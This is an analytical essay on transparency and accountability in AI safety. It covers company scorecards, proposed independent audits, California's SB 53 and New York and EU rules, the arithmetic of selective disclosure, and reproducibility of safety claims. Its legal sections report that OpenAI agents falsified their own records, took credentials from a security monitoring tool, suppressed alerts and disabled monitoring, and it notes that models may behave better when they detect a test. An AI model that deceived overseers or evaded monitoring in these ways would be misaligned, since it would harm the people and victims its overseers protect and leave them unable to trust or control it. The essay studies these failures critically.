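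A total score can also obscure how a company does on the promises that matter most. Anthropic scored 34 per cent for the version of its policy that still included the commitment to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. The criterion on pausing makes up just over 3 per cent of the total, and Anthropic earned half marks for it. Changing only that mark to zero would lower its overall score by less than two percentage points.

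The AI Safety Index goes a little beyond the documents by also using press reports and past incidents, and one of its indicators is whether staff seem able to report safety concerns without fear. The experts thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI, which did well for its speak-up culture in the framework study, failed on governance and accountability overall. Still, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also admits that it may undervalue safety culture because that is hard to measure.

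Grades might still embarrass companies into behaving better. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and pointed out that more than half had answered it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI did not answer this survey after answering every previous one.

### No scorecard for small nonprofits

All three scorecards cover companies that build AI models, and none includes MIRI, Redwood Research or METR. There seems to be no comparable rating of AI safety nonprofits. The closest substitutes are the pseudonymous reviewer's yearly comparisons of charities and Omega's critiques. Both depended on a few people who would not give their names, and neither used a fixed set of questions.

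This is partly reasonable, because a small research group is much less likely to cause a disaster than a company training the most capable models. But donors would still benefit from a scorecard, and it could have far fewer than 65 criteria. A funder could ask each nonprofit how many projects it ran last year, what each cost, which ones it abandoned, who outside the organisation read its private research, and whether departing staff signed anything that stopped them from criticising it. MIRI could have answered all of these questions without revealing a dangerous idea.

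A nonprofit scorecard would have the same problem if it relied on written policies. For example, Conjecture, though a company, had detailed secrecy rules that would have earned it high marks for documentation, but those rules left most of the important decisions to its chief executive.

### The proposal for independent audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding kind of check, in which auditors would assess safety and security at frontier companies. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some of it should stay confidential and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. The audits would work similarly to financial ones, in which auditors examine a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can use.

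Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They might examine the inner workings of its models, how it trains them, how it allocates its computing power and the records of its safety decisions. They could also interview staff, including about aspects of whistleblowing that scorecards can't measure. They would cover models that the company uses only internally, as well as the products it sells.

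How much they saw would depend on how certain they needed to be. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | What an audit would provide | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the companies with the most capable models |
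| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that a person reviews every change its AI agents make to its training software. In a basic audit, the auditors might read the company's description of the review process and test the agents. At the second level, they might pick a hundred changes, ask for the review records and interview the reviewers. At the fourth level, they would also have to establish that nobody had fabricated the records or hidden other changes. The proposal calls for research and trial audits to find out how to meet this very high standard.

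AI companies also change their models so often that an audit's conclusions could be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously, carry out new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and examine slower-moving matters such as safety culture from time to time.

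### Paying auditors and protecting secrets

The proposal does not specify who would pay. Companies usually pay for their own financial audits, which gives an auditor a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues want people to explore alternatives urgently. For example, all the frontier companies could pay into a common fund, which would choose an auditor for each of them. A company could still complain about its auditor, but it could not hire a more agreeable one itself.

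Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, whoever pays them, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards.

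To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version. This would be clearly better than a public report alone, because the directors could read findings that the company wanted to keep from its competitors. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

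The proposal also suggests having AI systems summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. This is risky because the auditors could not check the AI's work against the original information. METR's investigators caught some of the mistakes that OpenAI's model made with the Hugging Face records only because they could look at the records themselves.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might expect to carry out some of the audits. Robert Trager, another contributor, is one of the experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index. These overlaps strengthen the case for having someone else check the auditors, though they are hard to avoid in such a small field, and contributors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

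### What companies have adopted since

Companies have accepted more outside scrutiny since January 2026, but only in part. The main examples are METR's joint risk report, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November.

These arrangements give evaluators some of the access the proposal recommends but much less independence, because the companies still have a large say in the terms. Under the proposal, an auditor could widen an investigation when something new came up, whereas METR needed OpenAI's agreement to do that.

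## What the law obliges companies to disclose

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed to let it. Legislators have begun to make some disclosure compulsory. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have made companies liable for harm their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53 too, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

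### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident involving its model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. An official analysis for the California Assembly describes the bill as "simply" requiring developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its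 reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A system card can serve as this report, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), and large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments and describe any outside involvement. Releasing a model before its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably break the law today.

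Companies may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles the redaction statement METR negotiated with OpenAI, except that here the company writes the statement and nobody outside it has seen the unredacted version.

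The public sees much less about models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from such models to California's Office of Emergency Services. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

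Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
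2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, obtained credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. They were taking a test of hacking skill, not one designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially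 raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the false entries METR found all looked like small experiments.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident fell below the threshold. That reading of the law is defensible, but it reflects poorly on the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the law and the earlier bill, SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed the earlier one. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That criterion fits the July attack better than the enacted law's threshold does.

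Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who now runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called in September for a federal rule making incident reporting "mandatory, not voluntary" (Carson, 2026, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*). His description of reporting as voluntary fits the July attack, since OpenAI could apparently have kept quiet about it without breaking SB 53. It is too broad for American law in general, because California requires companies to report the four kinds of incident above.

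OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, a day after linking it to its own agents and two weeks before any report would have been due. But Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. A more useful law would have made OpenAI report what its staff noticed in May and June, when no outsider could have complained.

In August, OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web noted in its headline that OpenAI had once fought the law.

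A later incident may fit the fourth category better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). These agents were doing ordinary work, not taking a test. Outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

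### What protection staff have

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or using contracts to stop them from doing so. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

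Winshell (2025) complained in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law covers the people most likely to know about a dangerous model. But it doesn't cover a billing engineer who happens to see a message about a cancelled safety test. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for telling the government about a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but a reckless decision may be neither.

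SB 53 protects staff only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Tomek Korbak's job at OpenAI probably made him a covered employee, but the law would not have protected what he told METR's investigators, because METR is not one of these recipients. It also does not protect staff who go to a newspaper, although the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted protection for public criticism as well.

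### An alleged breach and a lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages research. The Midas Project said these safeguards did not seem to be in place.

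OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its meaning in the report it published with the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

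In this case, the law awkwardly let OpenAI write the rule, apply it, and then explain what it had meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and a similar approach here would give companies a reason to write clearly. But no court has considered this dispute, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that maximum in its share offering. There seems to have been no fine so far.

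California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a badly secured environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

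These are one side's allegations, and the complaint does not define "losing control" in its opening pages, so the 80 incidents may include trivial ones. The gap between the two numbers is still the best evidence yet of how much a company can know without publishing it. The state got the larger figure only after opening an investigation. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer has.

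The unfair competition law sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company would owe about $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for either. If it instead counted one violation per misled customer, and there were a million such customers, they would owe $5 billion. The court orders California is seeking may matter more than the penalties.

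### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

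The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice as a recognised way to comply. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act by other means.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
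| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Models presumed risky above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials see | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Full framework, full model reports, incident reports |
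| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

California requires companies to disclose more to the public than Europe does, but Europe requires them to disclose more to its regulator. European officials can read a full model report, while the public may get only a summary. Charnock and colleagues note that the full report includes a description of how the company uses the model in developing and overseeing other models. California's approach is more useful to donors, journalists and job applicants, though an official with enough expert staff can do more with Europe's.

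New York's law improves on California's mainly in speed. It also gives the work to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which has experience supervising reluctant companies. But its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's, so it might not cover an attack like July's either, and it has no whistleblower section of its own.

The European code's reporting requirement would probably have covered the attack. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, even if nobody has died. There is some doubt about how far the requirement applies to a model that is not yet on the European market, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking. Any report would have gone to the European AI Office in confidence.

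### What Congress has and hasn't done

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the autumn of 2026. Much of the federal debate has been about whether to block state laws. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress in late 2025 to oppose a provision that would have overridden state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

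Carson wanted Congress to require companies to report incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the records. He also wanted independent auditors to have guaranteed access alongside government examiners. He doubted that oversight of such powerful systems should depend on their makers' promises.

For staff, the most relevant proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who report a serious danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Staff could not sign these rights away, which would defeat much of the purpose of OpenAI's old exit agreement. The bill would cover reports to regulators, Congress or managers, but not posts on social media. It does not appear to have become law.

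Anthropic has written its own AI safety bill, and had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

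The public learned the details of Anthropic's draft legislation from a leak, which reflects poorly on the company. Companies often draft legislation, and they know things about their business that legislators don't. But Anthropic asks for trust because of its openness about risk, and it could have published the draft and invited the criticism it ended up receiving.

### Organisations outside these laws

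MIRI, Redwood Research and METR train no frontier models, so none of the disclosure rules apply to them. This makes sense for preventing catastrophes, because a badly run research charity is unlikely to cause one, but the law does not help a donor find out what MIRI's private projects achieved. SB 53's whistleblower section also does not protect an evaluator's own staff, even if they spend months inside a covered company.

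The law leaves a more serious gap for companies with large plans and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, almost certainly falls below the $500 million revenue threshold. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to report critical incidents and could not punish its safety staff for speaking to the authorities. But it would not have to produce a framework or send summaries about internal risks. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model, which could be years away. According to O'Melveny, SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so the company might not be fined even if it failed to report an incident.

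The revenue test spares university laboratories and small startups from paperwork, which is a decent aim. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, and for a company that raises money from investors, it is also a poor guide to what the company can afford. A test based on annual spending on computing would catch a company like this one. The legislature foresaw part of the problem and acknowledged in its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and require another law.

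Most American charities must file a Form 990 with the tax authorities each year, and anyone may read it. The form gives the charity's income, spending and assets, the pay of its leaders and best-paid staff, and a short description of its three largest programmes. It also lists the directors, how many of them are independent, and any business deals with insiders. The OpenAI Foundation must file one too, though the form contains little about how the company the foundation controls tests its models.

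Lantern, the invented nonprofit whose board included the founder's brother, would have to disclose that family tie but not the agreement it makes departing staff sign. The form includes a question about whether the charity has a written whistleblower policy, but a yes-or-no answer is even less useful than the scorecards' marks for a speak-up culture.

MIRI's filings likewise show how much it spent, but not how many secret projects it had or which ones failed. Donors' names are usually blacked out in the public copy. Free services do not count as income on the form, so METR's free use of companies' models probably does not appear in its revenue. The information is also old by the time it is filed, since a charity with the usual extension can file its 2025 accounts as late as November 2026.

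### The case against compulsory disclosure

Newsom commissioned a study of these questions after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, under the motto "trust but verify". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the study's three leaders, later joined Anthropic's trust.

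The most respectable objection to disclosure is that details of a company's safeguards could help people or models get round them. Bommasani and colleagues answer that rules can be tailored to the subjects the public knows least about, such as testing before release. SB 53 also provides for redactions and confidential reports. Confidential reports create a smaller security risk, because an office that holds reports of every major developer's worst incidents is an attractive target for hackers. The statute (text on Counsel Stack) requires the state to protect the reports from unauthorised access, but governments sometimes fail to keep information secure.

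Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because nobody else knew what was in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is a reasonable objection to disclosing a list of datasets. It is a much weaker objection to SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets, and it has almost no force against a rule requiring a company to disclose that its agents broke into somebody else's computers.

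The cost of disclosure matters less for the largest companies than they sometimes suggest, because they already write system cards. It could matter for a small developer that had to complete a different form for each state. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues want states to harmonise their rules and set thresholds that exempt developers whose disclosures would achieve little. They concede that thresholds are imperfect and need regular revision, as Safe Superintelligence illustrates.

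The hardest objection to answer is that companies will treat the law as a form to fill in. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", plus a requirement to be honest about it. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises also has a reason to make vaguer ones. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 made such frameworks enforceable. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, though its lawyers presumably knew about the change.

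Bommasani and colleagues propose verifying what companies say through independent checks, legal protection for outsiders who test models, and incident reports that reveal problems the companies' disclosures missed. California adopted only part of this. SB 53 requires large developers to describe any outside assessment of their models but does not require them to get one, and in July its incident-reporting rule missed the most serious case yet. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better outside assessment and fuller incident reports among California's needs.

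## How secrecy changes the weight of a safety claim

Even where the law requires disclosure, AI companies mostly choose which safety tests to run and how much to publish about them. A reader who sees only the results an organisation picked should give each one less weight. Simple arithmetic shows how much less, though the numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how often any real safety test gives the wrong answer.

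### Announcing only the passes

Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of safe AI systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, and a reader initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the organisation runs the test once and always publishes the result, a pass raises the reader's belief that the system is safe from 50 to 75 per cent. Out of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, 120 would pass, and 90 of those would be safe.

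Suppose the organisation can run up to three independent tests like this one, stopping at the first pass and announcing it without mentioning any failures. Nearly every safe system will get an announcement, since the chance of failing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But an unsafe system fails all three only about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about 66 per cent of unsafe systems get an announcement too. A reader who knows how the organisation decides what to announce should raise their belief that the system is safe to only about 60 per cent.

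The announcement is true, but it omits how many attempts the pass took. Readers who knew the number should be 75 per cent confident after a pass at the first attempt, 30 per cent after a pass at the second and 6 per cent after a pass at the third. If the organisation could try up to ten times, the announcement alone would raise their confidence only to about 51 per cent, so it would be practically worthless as evidence.

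Real tests are rarely independent. If three tests always gave the same answer, the figure after passing all three would still be 75 per cent, the same as after passing one. Most companies' tests probably fall between fully independent and identical, because they look for related problems in the same model.

Selective reporting also weakens alarming results. A nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI might run three tests and announce only one that the system failed. That announcement should lower a reader's belief in safety to about 22 per cent, whereas failing a single test whose result was certain to be published would lower it to 12.5 per cent.

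AI companies have selected results in this way on a large scale, although the known case concerns models' capability rather than their safety. Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking in which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the ranking let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers had submitted models to the ranking for Cohere, a smaller competitor, so they had a grievance, but they also had data on about two million comparisons. They recommended that the ranking permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

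### When an organisation publishes nothing

Readers can sometimes learn more from an organisation's silence about a safety test than from a published pass. If they know that the organisation has run one test and always publishes passes, they can infer from its silence that the system failed. Their confidence that the system is safe should then fall to 12.5 per cent, as it would if the organisation had published the failure.

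Suppose instead that the organisation also withholds half of its results for reasons unrelated to what they show, such as trade secrets or information hazards. It now publishes 45 of the 90 passes by safe systems and 15 of the 30 passes by unsafe ones. It says nothing about the other 55 safe systems and 85 unsafe ones, so silence should lower a reader's belief that a system is safe to only about 39 per cent.

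An organisation with an unsafe system benefits from this, because readers cannot distinguish its failure from results withheld for good reasons. An organisation whose system passed but that had a legitimate reason to keep quiet loses, because readers are 39 per cent confident in its system when they should be 75 per cent confident. Safety hoarding for commercial reasons would make silence harder to interpret in the same way. A published pass still justifies 75 per cent confidence, because the unrelated secrecy hides the same proportion of passes by safe and unsafe systems.

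Grossman (1981) worked out the general argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller whose closed boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, may not lie, and can prove any statement at no cost. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, they should assume a box with no label is empty. Even a seller with few apples therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

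*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he leaves out would hurt the sale, so he tells them everything. But if buyers can take in only a few facts, he reports the most favourable ones, and they assume the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Readers of a long system card are in much the same position as these buyers.

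Milgrom acknowledged that the argument works only if buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The public can hardly ever check whether an AI company has reported everything it knows, though METR's redaction statement was a limited attempt to provide such a check.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that managers cannot prove they know nothing, so those with bad news can pretend to be uninformed.

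Even a small chance that a seller doesn't know what is in a box can let many other sellers hide bad news. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and there is a chance *q* that the seller never counted them. Buyers will pay for an unlabelled box according to the number of apples they expect in it, *t*, so a seller who has counted fewer than *t* will say nothing. An equation that Bertomeu and colleagues take from earlier work then reduces to *q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/200. If one seller in ten never counted, *t* is about 24, so every seller who knows that a box holds fewer than 24 apples can stay quiet. If half never counted, *t* is about 41.

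Bertomeu and colleagues also show that this is equivalent to disclosure being sometimes free and sometimes impossibly expensive. An organisation that has not run a test therefore looks the same from outside as one that has a result it cannot safely release. For weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not tell which was the case.

An organisation could remove much of this doubt by announcing a test before running it and promising to publish the result by a certain date. It could still withhold dangerous details, but readers would know that a result existed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a weaker option, in which evaluators disclose a review's existence, purpose and dates but not its findings, and objects that outsiders would learn nothing about what the evaluators found. That is right if every review stays private, but if companies normally published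 favourable reviews, readers could draw conclusions from one that a company withheld.

Leaks can also reveal what an organisation knew. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that managers sometimes release information only after investors have learned bad news from somebody else, to show that things are less bad than feared. This reveals that they had been withholding it. If an AI company answers a leak in June with reassuring test results from March, readers learn both that the results were fairly good and that the company withheld them for three months.

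### Whether companies' silence is random

The illustration assumed that the organisation withheld half its results regardless of what they showed. If real companies withhold bad news more often than good, readers should be more suspicious of their silence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested something similar by comparing successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of the changes.

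Zhu traced 710 commitments. In their accounts, the companies failed to clearly identify 64 per cent of the important changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even in general terms. About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies failed to identify 70 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Some of these omissions may be innocent oversights by people who described the changes they had in mind and missed the rest. But oversight alone would not make the summaries favour good news. The gap between 70 and 52 per cent suggests that companies are also less forthcoming about unwelcome changes, though it is too small for readers to assume that every unannounced change is a weakening.

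These figures depend on many judgments about what counts as an important change. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first set, and no human other than Zhu made them independently. The frameworks are also public, so a patient reader can find the changes, whereas outside readers can't examine a test result that a company never released. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several versions of its framework.

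An anonymous former OpenAI researcher described a similar imbalance in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, saying that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. This is only one person's account, but it fits the resistance that Steven Adler and others met when they tried to publish research on risks.

### Claims that nobody outside can reproduce

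Scientists usually test a surprising result by trying to reproduce it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that AI claims with more serious consequences are often harder to reproduce, which they call an "evidential inversion". Outsiders can usually rerun a standard image-recognition test because its creators have released the images and the code. But when a company reports that experts found its model gave little help with biological weapons, outsiders often get a paragraph of prose without the test procedure or the threshold for "little". The company may still rely on that result when it decides to release the model to millions of people.

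Vishwarupe and colleagues' ranking of claims by reproducibility rests on judgment rather than measurement, but their basic observation is sound. Their example is the disclosure for Claude Mythos Preview, which they regard as the most cooperative they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

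Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found little sign of independent checking in published research either. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with outside checks could be as high as about 28 per cent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Navaie also argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than most, because researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when people or the system itself try to get round the test.

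Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to set rules for papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough. Researchers would list every such claim, state exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | When it applies | What researchers provide | What they may conclude |
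|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Release would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | Full material for approved reviewers, and a public summary | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not that the model is safe to release |

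The third level is the best part of the proposal. Researchers could keep a dangerous test secret but could not then use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. This would remove some of the benefit of calling a result too sensitive to share, without forcing anyone to publish instructions for making a weapon.

In the first year, the conference would only add questions to its submission form. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential material from at most five papers. The panel's members would come from universities and government AI institutes, and could not judge the work of anyone they had collaborated with in the previous five years. From the third year, each accepted paper would carry a label showing how far outsiders had been able to check it.

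The main weakness is that companies make most of their important safety claims in system cards, which they do not submit to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy that peer review gives their most significant work. That may be true of their research papers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly released models without a conference's approval. Governments or large customers could probably achieve more by applying the same three levels to system cards.

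Reproducing a test's result does not show that the test is sound. If a model can recognise when someone is testing it and behave better, every laboratory that reruns the test may get the same falsely reassuring result.

### Should safety research go through peer review?

In peer review, other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Much AI safety research appears first on company websites, preprint servers or forums such as LessWrong, and some of it is never published anywhere else. Transformer argued that the field had escaped the slow habits of universities but had lost their safeguards and some of the public trust those safeguards bring.

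David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said they were too busy, did not know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason should worry outsiders most, because people who all know each other may share the same mistakes.

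Those mistakes can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Transformer quoted researchers who feared that studies of AI "scheming" were repeating the errors of scientists who tried to teach apes language about fifty years ago. A small group of people who already expect AI to be dangerous may see hostile intent in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation.

Defenders of the field say formal review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have handed the job to ChatGPT that one major conference has condemned the practice. Two readers responded to Transformer's criticism without giving figures. One said that most researchers from MATS, a leading training programme in the field, do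 publish at major conferences, and the other thought the criticism was a few years out of date.

Open criticism online can be quicker and harsher than a referee's report. Forum readers got Omega to clarify its figures on Redwood's funding, and a contractor's post pushed Epoch AI to explain its agreement with OpenAI. But nobody has to read a forum post, so one without critical comments may be correct or may have attracted no expert readers. With a peer-reviewed paper, at least a few people have had the job of looking for faults.

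It makes sense to use both forum criticism and formal review, by posting a paper online at once and submitting it for review later. Neither does much about selective publication, because forum critics and referees can only examine what an organisation shows them. A company's internal review is no substitute for either. A former employee told Transformer that at OpenAI, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right.

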